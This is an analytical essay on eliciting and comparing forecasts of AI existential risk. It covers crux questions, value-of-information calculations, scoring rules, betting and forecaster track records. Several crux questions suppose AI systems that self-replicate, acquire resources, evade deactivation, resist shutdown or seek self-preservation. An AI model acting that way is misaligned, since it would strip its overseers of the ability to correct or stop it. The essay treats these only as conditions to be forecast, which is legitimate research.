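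In a 2023 adversarial collaboration that barely changed either group's forecasts, Rosenberg and colleagues asked sceptical and concerned forecasters about "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median probability of its arrival by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. If nearly all the risk comes from such systems, the concerned group's 20% forecast of existential catastrophe implies a probability of about 23% given powerful AI, and the sceptics' 0.12% implies about 0.13%. These figures are rough because they combine medians, and the sceptics may expect powerful AI to arrive decades later in the century than the concerned group does. Even so, the groups clearly disagreed mostly about what would follow from powerful AI, and hardly at all about whether it would arrive this century.

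A large disagreement about C can also be irrelevant to U. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before deployment, and the median sceptic gave 10%. Yet in both camps, the median participant would not have changed their forecast of existential catastrophe on learning whether the government had done so.

### How much an answer would move one person

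Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's forecast of U. The organisers asked participants 33 of them as "flash" questions, to be answered in about ten minutes, and four as longer questions that took about an hour. Participants gave P(C) and P(U|C), and the researchers calculated P(U|not C) with the formula above.

To rank the questions, the researchers needed to combine the size of a change with its probability. An event that would multiply someone's forecast by ten is of little use as a crux if they are almost certain it won't happen. Value of information (VOI) is the average change a person expects, weighted by how likely each answer is:

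VOI = P(C) × D[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U|not C), P(U)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities. For a new forecast q and an old forecast p,

D[q, p] = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

It is zero when the new forecast equals the old one. The published figures match this formula with logarithms to base 10.

Take a concerned participant with P(U) = 25% who gives a crux a 20% probability. If the crux event happens, their forecast will fall to 6.1%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The first change has a divergence of 0.0543 and the second 0.0025. Weighted by 20% and 80%, these divergences add up to a VOI of 0.0128.

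That number is hard to interpret alone, so Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the largest VOI the person could get from any question. That maximum comes from learning for certain whether U will happen. This participant would then have a 25% chance of moving to 100% and a 75% chance of moving to 0%, for a VOI of 0.244. The crux's VOI is about 5% of this maximum. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the percentage.

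Dividing by each person's maximum also corrects for how the measure treats small probabilities. The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But the raw divergence is almost nine times as large for the change from 15% to 18%. After the division, the change from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about six times as much as the other.

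Sceptics can't consistently expect large changes in their forecasts in any case, because a sceptic who expected to become worried should already be worried. Someone at 0.1%, for example, can't consistently see more than a 10% chance that they will later be above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

The most informative question resolving by 2030 had a median VOI of 2.43% of the maximum in the concerned group and 1.15% among the sceptics. If each participant gets their own best question, the medians rise to 5.29% and 9.53%. People in the same camp therefore often had different cruxes.

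Six of the questions had no value for the median participant in either camp. They included whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, and whether AI would become as politically divisive as environmental protection. Some may have failed because of their wording. Both camps thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to seek resources and self-preservation regardless of their final goals, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this tendency scored zero. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another complained that the answer depended entirely on who was judging.

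### The crux that would bring the camps closer

A question can be informative to two people without reducing their disagreement, since the answer may move their forecasts in the same direction or further apart. The *value of discrimination* (VOD) is how much two people expect their disagreement to shrink once they learn the answer. It is positive if they expect to end up closer together and negative if they expect to end up further apart.

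The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that state-of-the-art models can, "in the wild", devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and evade being deactivated. METR, called ARC Evals at the time, tests whether leading AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. The researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, and in 49 of the 121 pairs, one of the two versions of this question would reduce disagreement more than any other crux.

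The researchers illustrate the result with one pair, Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of existential catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Probability that an evaluator finds the three abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

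The researchers weight the two possible gaps using a probability of 22%, which comes from the geometric mean of the odds for Blake's 15% and Yael's 31.5%. They report that the expected gap falls by 5.35%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. But 5.35% is the reduction on their logarithmic scale, and they have apparently applied it to a gap in percentage points. Weighting the two gaps directly gives 21.7 points, a fall of about one point, or 4.6%. Either way, the best crux they found leaves about 95% of the disagreement.

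Blake's forecast hardly changes whether or not evaluators find the abilities. Finding them would widen the gap, because Yael would become more worried, and not finding them would narrow it slightly, because Yael would become a little less worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to the discovery, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance of happening.

The expected convergence also depends on whose probability of C one uses. Yael can't expect to become less worried, for the same reason that a consistent sceptic can't expect to become more worried. The expected gap is still 22.7 points with Yael's own 31.5%, but 20.9 with Blake's 15%. So the fall of one point comes from giving some weight to Blake's view that Yael overestimates how likely the discovery is, not from evidence that both people expect to bring them together.

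The question cannot resolve as "no" before its deadline of 31 December 2030. As of late 2026, AI systems are much better at working for long periods without supervision than they were when participants answered in the spring of 2023, so the participants' probabilities for the three abilities are out of date. A "yes" still requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three.

### Waiting for one's own side

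For each camp, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned camp's question was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, would say their probability of existential catastrophe had halved. The sceptics' question was whether, in 2030, the median superforecaster from the XPT would put the probability of extinction by AI at 5% or more.

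Sceptics trusted alignment researchers less than the concerned group trusted superforecasters. A change of mind among superforecasters would give the concerned group 0.43% of its maximum VOI, whereas a change among alignment researchers would give the median sceptic nothing. One sceptic, Gus, explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later. The alignment question was therefore the most likely to widen the gap between the groups. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example, a concerned participant's forecast would fall from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't, while the sceptic's would not change.

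The researchers think participants were more likely treating a change of mind as evidence than showing tribal loyalty. If people whose reasoning you trust become much less worried by 2030, they have probably learned something important, even if you can't say now what it will be. On this reading, the answer is informative because it summarises many possible discoveries that no single question covers. That also makes it a poor guide to the disagreement, because it shows whom each camp listens to but not what would persuade those people.

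The other leading questions are informative about the substance of the disagreement. The concerned group's top five included the METR question and one on whether careful people would agree on a theoretical solution to alignment. Sceptics were more interested in concrete harms and dangers, such as AI deciding the result of an election, or superforecasters becoming confident that a technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100. They had often objected that killing everyone is difficult, so evidence that it was becoming easier would matter to them.

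Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that what happens by 2030 explains little of the disagreement about 2100. That seems right for each question they asked, taken alone, but they didn't ask how participants would respond to several surprising answers together. They also acknowledge that better questions may exist.

### Looking for better questions

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a separate project by the same institute, tried to find better questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction by AI by 2100, and then named events that would change it substantially and that they considered at least 10% likely. An event could depend on an earlier one, in which case it had to be at least 10% likely if the earlier one happened. These chains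 of conditions branch like a tree, which gives the method its name.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters rated their value of information (VOI). The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 platform questions. The highest-scoring question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and an ineffectual response, averaged 6.34% of the maximum VOI, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

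Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025; chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 40). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The "nine times" figure comes from only eight raters and could easily change with another eight. The popular questions were also easy to beat, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected these for what they would reveal about extinction. The raters were relatively sceptical about AI risk, so the ratio may not hold for worried experts. The study does support the modest claim that asking people what would change their minds produces more informative questions than picking popular ones.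 The method takes a lot of work, however, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews with only one or two finished questions from each.

### Capabilities or consequences: the economists' forecasts

With more respondents, researchers can use conditional questions to measure how much of a group's disagreement comes from each part of the forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) did this for the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and, by the Forecasting Research Institute's count, included 69 economists, 52 professionals in AI industry and policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

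Respondents received three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios described only capabilities, and the instructions reminded respondents that regulation or practical difficulties might delay adoption. Respondents gave a probability for each scenario and forecast growth, employment and inequality, both overall and assuming each scenario came true.

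The researchers wanted to know whether economists disagree about the future because they expect different levels of AI progress or because they expect different effects from the same progress. Respondents gave low, middle and high forecasts for several outcomes, both overall and for the rapid scenario. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each set of answers. They then used each respondent's two distributions and probability of the rapid scenario to work out what that person must expect if progress is slow or moderate.

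We can then imagine drawing possible values for growth in 2030 by picking a scenario, then an economist, then a value from that economist's distribution for that scenario. The law of total variance divides the variance of these values into four parts that add up to 100%.

| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
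| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the growth forecasts comes from how unsure each economist was. Disagreement between economists accounts for 16.4%, and nearly all of it concerns what happens to growth at a given level of AI. The same holds for the other outcomes and dates. Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against Cunningham, who had concluded in 2025 that the disagreement was about the AI rather than the economics.

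Despite the 0.3% figure, economists disagreed about AI progress. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario a probability of anywhere from 16.8% to 60%. But they mostly thought that the scenario made little difference to growth by 2030, with median forecasts of 2.0% a year under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. So even sharp disagreement about which scenario will occur can't make their forecasts differ much.

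The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, their difference counts as disagreement *within* a scenario, even though they disagree about AI progress. This probably matters little, because the two medians are only 0.6 points apart. A more serious problem is that "rapid" has no upper limit, so one respondent may imagine AI that just meets the description while another imagines something far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but believe from the written explanations that most respondents understood the scenarios similarly. They also dropped between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, because the overall and rapid forecasts could not both be right.

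The main conclusion is still convincing for these economists. It may not extend to the dispute between economists and people in the AI industry who expect explosive growth, since few respondents held such views. Under rapid progress, the survey's AI experts forecast growth of 5.3% in 2050, compared with the economists' 3.5%, so these two groups also expected different effects when given the same description of AI.

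### Where conditional answers mislead

A conditional forecast can differ from an estimate of what C would cause, because C is also evidence about the world. Someone may think catastrophe is more likely if governments pass strict AI laws by 2030, even if they expect the laws to help, because they think governments would pass them only if AI had become frightening. The prompt in the 2023 project ("conditional on this question resolving positively") allowed participants to consider either the effect of C alone or everything that C would reveal about the world. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most did the latter, so they draw few conclusions about whether the events themselves would be good or bad. An organiser who wants the causal effect has to ask for it, as Karger and colleagues did in the economic survey. They told respondents to estimate the effect of each proposed policy in isolation,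 ignoring the conditions under which a government might adopt it.

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. In the 2023 project, ten of the 22 participants said that world economic growth above 15% in any year before 2070 would raise their probability of existential catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI. Others reasoned that if people had got that much work out of AI, they must have learned to control it. Both views are inferences about AI rather than value judgments, but someone who saw only whether each probability rose or fell might think the participants disagreed about whether growth is good.

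Forecasts conditional on very unlikely events are unstable. One question asked how likely existential catastrophe would be if, by 2030, there were two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Between the ten-minute and hour-long versions, the median answer fell from 37% to 17% in the concerned group and rose from 0.32% to 1.3% among the sceptics. The organisers had tightened the wording in between, which may explain part of the change, but participants also had little to constrain their answers. The median sceptic gave this condition a probability of about 0.25%, so raising P(U|C) from 0.32% to 1.3% adds only about 0.002 percentage points to P(U), and almost any answer is consistent with the rest of a person's forecasts. The answers also can't be checked if the condition is never met.

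Participants may also picture different versions of the same condition. If the question is whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine a system that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines a harmless laboratory result that technically meets the criteria. Their estimates of P(U|C) then differ partly because they have different ideas of C. James, a sceptic, raised this problem with the METR crux, noting that models might only barely have the three abilities. Zoe, in the concerned group, thought a positive finding would make her slightly *less* worried, because it would show that evaluators could detect the danger by 2030.

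Value words can also reappear in the condition, as in "If governments adopt adequate regulation, how likely is an AI catastrophe?" If "adequate" means enough to prevent a catastrophe, the answer is close to zero by definition. If it means proportionate to the danger, respondents will imagine stricter or looser laws depending on how they weigh the drawbacks of regulation against the harm it would prevent. Their answers will then differ even if they agree about what any particular law would do.

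Some of the 2023 questions came close to this. One asked about a theoretical solution to alignment, and its outcome depended on whether experts chosen by the concerned group determined that "most people who thought about this carefully" agreed there was one. Sceptics and concerned participants both gave it a 5% chance. If it happened, the concerned median would fall to 2%, while the sceptical median would stay at 0.1%. Part of that difference may come from how the two groups view the judges.

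Organisers can avoid the problem by defining C as carefully as U. For a question about AI taking power away from people, McCaslin and colleagues listed events that would count if they happened by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months.

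## Paying for accuracy when the answer will be known

Conditional questions can show where two forecasts differ, but they don't stop a forecaster from shading every number. Organisers try to discourage this by paying for accuracy. The forecaster states a probability, and once the question resolves, the organiser pays according to a formula announced in advance.

### A formula that rewards honesty

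The most obvious payment rule gives forecasters a reason to overstate their confidence. Let r be the reported probability, and suppose the organiser pays r dollars if the event happens and 1 − r dollars if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 20% expects 0.2r + 0.8(1 − r), or 0.8 − 0.6r, which is highest at r = 0, so they expect to earn most by claiming to be certain that the event won't happen.

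The quadratic rule pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a version of it in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. For a forecaster with credence p, the expected payment is

p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when r = p and lowers the expected payment for any other report. Someone who thinks the probability is 20% expects 84 cents if they report 20% and 83 cents if they report 30%.

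The forecaster's hopes about the outcome don't change which report is best for them. Suppose they would give $1,000 for the event to happen. That adds $1,000 × p to their expected gain whether they report 5% or 50%, so the best report is still p.

Under the quadratic rule, small distortions carry small penalties. With a maximum payment of $100, exaggerating by 10 percentage points costs $1 on average, and someone who believes 0.1% but reports 1% loses less than a cent. A logarithmic rule suits rare events better. It pays according to log r if the event happens and log(1 − r) if it doesn't, where r is the reported probability, and its expected penalty for misreporting is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. Reporting 1% when you believe 0.1% then costs about a quarter as much as reporting 30% when you believe 20%, compared with less than a hundredth as much under the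 quadratic rule. But the logarithmic rule imposes an infinite loss, which no organiser can collect, on anyone who reports 0% for an event that happens.

Because the penalties are small, a modest outside reward can outweigh them. Suppose a campaigner gets attention worth $2 to them for every 10 percentage points they add to their forecast. If they believe the probability is 20% and the maximum payment is $100, they do best by reporting 30%. The organiser would have to raise the maximum to $1,000 to cut the exaggeration to one percentage point.

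### When a dollar is worth less after the event

The derivation also assumes that a dollar is equally useful whether or not the event happens. Let w1 be what a dollar is worth to the forecaster if it happens, and w0 what it is worth if it doesn't. The forecaster now maximises

p × w1 × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × w0 × [1 − r²]

At the maximum, p × w1 × (1 − r) equals (1 − p) × w0 × r, which gives

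r = p × w1 / (p × w1 + (1 − p) × w0)

For a forecaster whose credence is 20%, with w0 set to 1, the best reports are as follows.

| Worth of a dollar if the event happens (w1) | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 33.3% |

The rule is easier to see in odds. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. If a dollar is worth a quarter as much after the event, the best report is odds of 1 to 16, or 5.9%. After human extinction a dollar is worth nothing, so a forecaster who cares only about the payment should report 0% unless they are certain of extinction.

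This distortion arises when the event would change how useful extra money is to the forecaster. Dread doesn't cause it by itself. A person who dreads a disaster would still report honestly under the quadratic rule if the disaster would leave extra money exactly as useful to them as before.

The statistician Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) how to derive a person's probabilities from their choices among bets. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the game theorist Robert Aumann raised a difficulty. In his example, a man thinks his beloved wife has an even chance of surviving an upcoming operation. He can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. He may well prefer to bet on her survival, because money would mean little to him without her. Anyone who inferred his probabilities from that choice would conclude that he thinks she will probably live.

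In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, Kadane and Winkler (1988) showed that the probabilities elicited by bets and scoring rules can depend on stakes the expert already has in the event, as well as on the payments the organiser offers. These methods recover the expert's credence only if the expert has no such stakes.

Without that condition, choices alone may not identify the probability. A report of 5.9% could come from a forecaster with a credence of 5.9% for whom a dollar is always worth the same, or from one with a credence of 20% who would get a quarter of the usual benefit from a dollar after the event. These two forecasters would make the same choice in every small money bet on that event. Switching to another proper scoring rule doesn't help, because the forecaster would still use the same weighted probability in place of their credence. An organiser who knew w1/w0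 could correct the distortion, but to learn it they would have to ask forecasters about their values, which payment was supposed to make unnecessary.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) argued in *State-Dependent Utilities* that the "unique" probability in theories like Savage's depends on which prize one treats as equally valuable in every outcome. Suppose an AI disaster would halve what a dollar buys but leave a sack of rice as useful as before. Someone who thinks the disaster has a 20% chance would report 11.1% if paid in dollars and 20% if paid in rice.

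For many AI questions the problem hardly arises, because a dollar is worth about the same to most people whatever a model scores on, say, a mathematics test. Mass unemployment is different. Suppose a worker and a shareholder both think it has a 20% chance of happening, and neither is trying to influence anybody. The worker would lose their job, so they might value a dollar twice as much if it happened and report 33%. The shareholder would get rich, so they might value a dollar half as much and report 11%.

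### Caution, confusion and contests

The quadratic rule also creates a gamble. Someone who reports 20% gets 96 cents if the event doesn't happen and 36 cents if it does. A risk-averse person will move their report towards 50%, accepting a slightly lower average payment to bring the two amounts closer together. If their satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, they will report about 26% when they believe the probability is 20%.

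Economists deal with this by paying in chances to win a fixed prize. A forecaster who would have received 96 cents gets a 96% chance of the prize instead. There are then only two possible results, winning and not winning, so attitudes to risk no longer matter in theory. (If the prize is worth less after the event, the earlier distortion remains.)

People don't respond to this rule as the theory predicts. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) asked participants to report probabilities they had already been told, so an honest answer was easy to recognise. Participants who received detailed information about the incentives misreported more often than those who didn't, and their errors tended towards 50%. In a separate test that didn't involve beliefs, people chose directly from the gambles that the rule offers, and most didn't choose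 the one that is best in theory.

A pull towards the middle does little harm to a forecast of 40%, but it could turn a 0.1% forecast of catastrophe into 2%. An organiser might do better to tell participants briefly that honest forecasts earn the most, and give the formula only to those who ask.

Prizes for the best forecaster encourage people to exaggerate their probabilities. Suppose a hundred people all give an event a 90% chance, and only the best score wins. Someone who reports 90% will tie with the others, but someone who alone reports 100% has a 90% chance of winning outright. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe, even under a proper scoring rule. A public leaderboard could have the same effect without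 any prize money.

### What payment did to partisan answers

American political surveys offer the best evidence that paying for accuracy can remove values from factual answers. Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. They may believe different things, or they may be answering to show support for their party.

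In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned some respondents to receive rewards for correct answers. The rewards cut the gap between the parties' answers by more than half. In a second experiment, they also paid some respondents a smaller amount for answering "don't know", and the gap fell by about 80%.

Someone who is paid only for correct answers loses nothing by guessing, and may guess in their party's favour. Paying for "don't know" gives them a reason not to guess. If a correct answer earns $1 and "don't know" earns 30 cents, a person who wants the money will answer only if they are more than 30% confident. The 80% result therefore suggests that people had little confidence in many of their partisan answers.

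*You Cannot Be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) found that paying people in nationally representative samples for accurate answers about economic conditions cut partisan differences roughly in half.

Researchers disagree about what the paid answers show. Payment may get people to say what they already believed, or it may make them think harder, in which case the unpaid answer was sincere but careless. Prior and colleagues allow for both, since their hypothesis covers people who already knew the less flattering answer and people who could have worked it out. Respondents may also guess which answer the researchers will mark as correct and give it without believing it.

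Later experiments found less insincerity. Berinsky's *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018) found little sign that people who endorse political rumours do so only to express support for their side. Peterson and Iyengar (2021) paid respondents for correct answers and let them look up information first. They concluded that cheerleading widened the partisan gap only modestly, and that payment did not change which news sources each side preferred. So if values influence where people look for evidence, paying for accuracy may not remove that influence.

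Some of the gap in unpaid surveys seems to come from what people report rather than what they believe, but the share varies with the questions and the payment. It isn't known how much of the gap between AI sceptics and worried researchers arises this way. An organiser could find out by giving both groups the same short-range questions and paying a random half of each. The XPT can't be used to measure this, because the Forecasting Research Institute built incentives for accuracy into the whole tournament. Most AI risk forecasters also give their answers some thought and attach reasons to them, so paying them would probably remove less careless cheerleading than paying the average respondent to a political survey.

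### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets on extinction can take the money in advance, since they couldn't collect winnings afterwards. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

Both payments happen while people are alive to spend the money, so the bet avoids the problem of worthless winnings. If Yudkowsky values a dollar in 2030 the same as a dollar in 2017, he gains on average only if p is above 50%, since 100 must be greater than (1 − p) × 200. Under that assumption, the bet would be very informative about p.

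But the terms are also those of a loan. Let d be how much a dollar in 2030 matters to him compared with one in 2017 because of the wait, and w how much more or less useful it will be if the world survives. He should accept if

100 > (1 − p) × d × w × 200

If he would otherwise borrow at 5% a year above inflation and w is 1, he should accept at any p above about 6%. If he would otherwise borrow at 5.5%, he should accept even if he thinks the risk is zero.

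Caplan's side of the bet is just as hard to interpret. If he could have earned 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, the bet is worthwhile for him as long as he puts the risk below about 35%. Two people who both put the risk at 20% could therefore make this bet, and each would expect to profit.

The bet is, in effect, a loan at about 5.5% real interest. Comparing it with an ordinary loan that has the same payments would not isolate p, because nobody repays an ordinary loan after extinction either. Offering the bet at several prices would show the highest rate the believer accepts, and so put a bound on (1 − p) × d × w. Separating p from d and w would still require outside information about how much the believer values money later.

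Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) applied similar reasoning to financial markets in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to make them much richer, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them later. Both expectations push real interest rates up, so high rates could reflect fear of AI or enthusiasm about it.

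The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet has further limits. Caplan bears the risk that Yudkowsky won't pay, and $100 is small compared with the publicity both men got for their views. Still, unlike a conversation, the bet fixes a date and terms that neither man can later revise, and it will cost Yudkowsky money if he is wrong.

### What the resolved XPT questions show

Short-range questions avoid most of these difficulties. Four of the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025 concerned AI performance. For each of the four, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

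| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad result shows how much one surprise can affect a score. Under the quadratic rule, the experts' forecast of 8.6% scored 0.1646 and the superforecasters' 2.3% scored 0.0455, a difference of 0.1191. Had no system reached the gold standard, the superforecasters would have led by only 0.0069, so anyone scoring the two groups before July 2025 would have found them almost tied.

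The experts beat the superforecasters on all four AI outcomes, but the two groups had nearly identical accuracy across the 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Superforecasters came closer on two climate questions, which helps explain why overall accuracy was so similar. The median climate expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

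In both fields, the specialists expected more from the technology than the generalists did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate. This looks more like general optimism about one's own field than special insight into AI, although two fields are a small sample.

Individual XPT forecasters did far better than educated members of the public, but did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored both algorithms. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

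### LEAP's record so far

LEAP's forecasts have had less time to resolve, but some early results show the same pattern. Its fourth survey, in late 2025, asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so the 2026 forecast was too low.

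A reader's comment under that post makes the jump look less dramatic. The set contained 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by at least one AI system from three to five.

The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked about METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human expert) that AI completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos three days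 before the survey closed. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two.

On this measure, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts did. They also expected AI to reach eight hours at 80% success in 2028, while experts expected 2030. The XPT's finding that superforecasters expect slower AI progress than experts may therefore be out of date, at least for software tasks.

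Resolution rules can also keep a good prediction from earning a good score. In the ninth survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the *initial* public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this didn't count because both models were already public. A forecaster who foresaw the government's willingness to step in therefore gets no credit for it yet.

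### Forecasters with other views and motives

A survey collected forecasts of AI progress in 2025 from 421 volunteers, a group unusually worried about AI. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. If fear had inflated their forecasts, they should have overestimated progress.

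Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the forecasters' median prediction was almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they expected AI to score 62%, and it reached 82%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did.

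They did overestimate how many Americans would call computers or technological change the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%. XPT participants with strong beliefs in AI risk similarly overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Perhaps worried people overestimate how worried others are or will soon become.

Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the same survey, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Each did worst on a question where they had predicted too much progress. The three may not be typical of the staff, who could choose whether to attach their names to their results.

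Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and ranked groups of forecasters in a similar order to the XPT's AI results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Leaders of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic. They have reasons to talk up their products, so their forecasts could have been insincere and still fairly accurate because progress happened to be fast.

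### Honest forecasts that miss

A proper scoring rule can't supply knowledge that forecasters lack. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers, warns that its respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. Their answers to many questions differed so much that most must have been far from the truth, and the wording of the questions also affected the answers. These problems can arise even when every respondent answers sincerely.

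Skilled forecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the case at hand. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests that this method may do worse on AI than reasoning from a big idea, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. The essay also gives the opposing view that nothing is wrong with the method. One in 20 events given a 5% chance should happen, and because AI capabilities tend to improve together, all the misses from 2022 to 2026 may be a single piece of bad luck.

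That argument affects how strongly the four XPT results favour the experts. If the results were independent, the product of the ratios between the two groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If faster general progress produced all four, the evidence is closer to a single ratio of between 2 and 4.

Pure bad luck is a less plausible explanation because forecasters in an older tournament also underestimated benchmark progress, before the period that the bad-luck argument covers. Open Philanthropy commissioned the tournament's questions on AI from the forecasting platform Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of the 111 had resolved when Prieto (2023) analysed them in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. However, the forecasters overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications.

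### Why accuracy has not settled the long-range dispute

In 2023, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* argued for trusting superforecasters' long-range estimates over those of domain experts. It based this partly on limited evidence about each group's record, including a study that found academics and superforecasters made equally good single guesses but superforecasters gave better ranges. The XPT's short-range results, which came later, don't support that reason, because the two groups were equally accurate overall and superforecasters were less accurate on AI questions.

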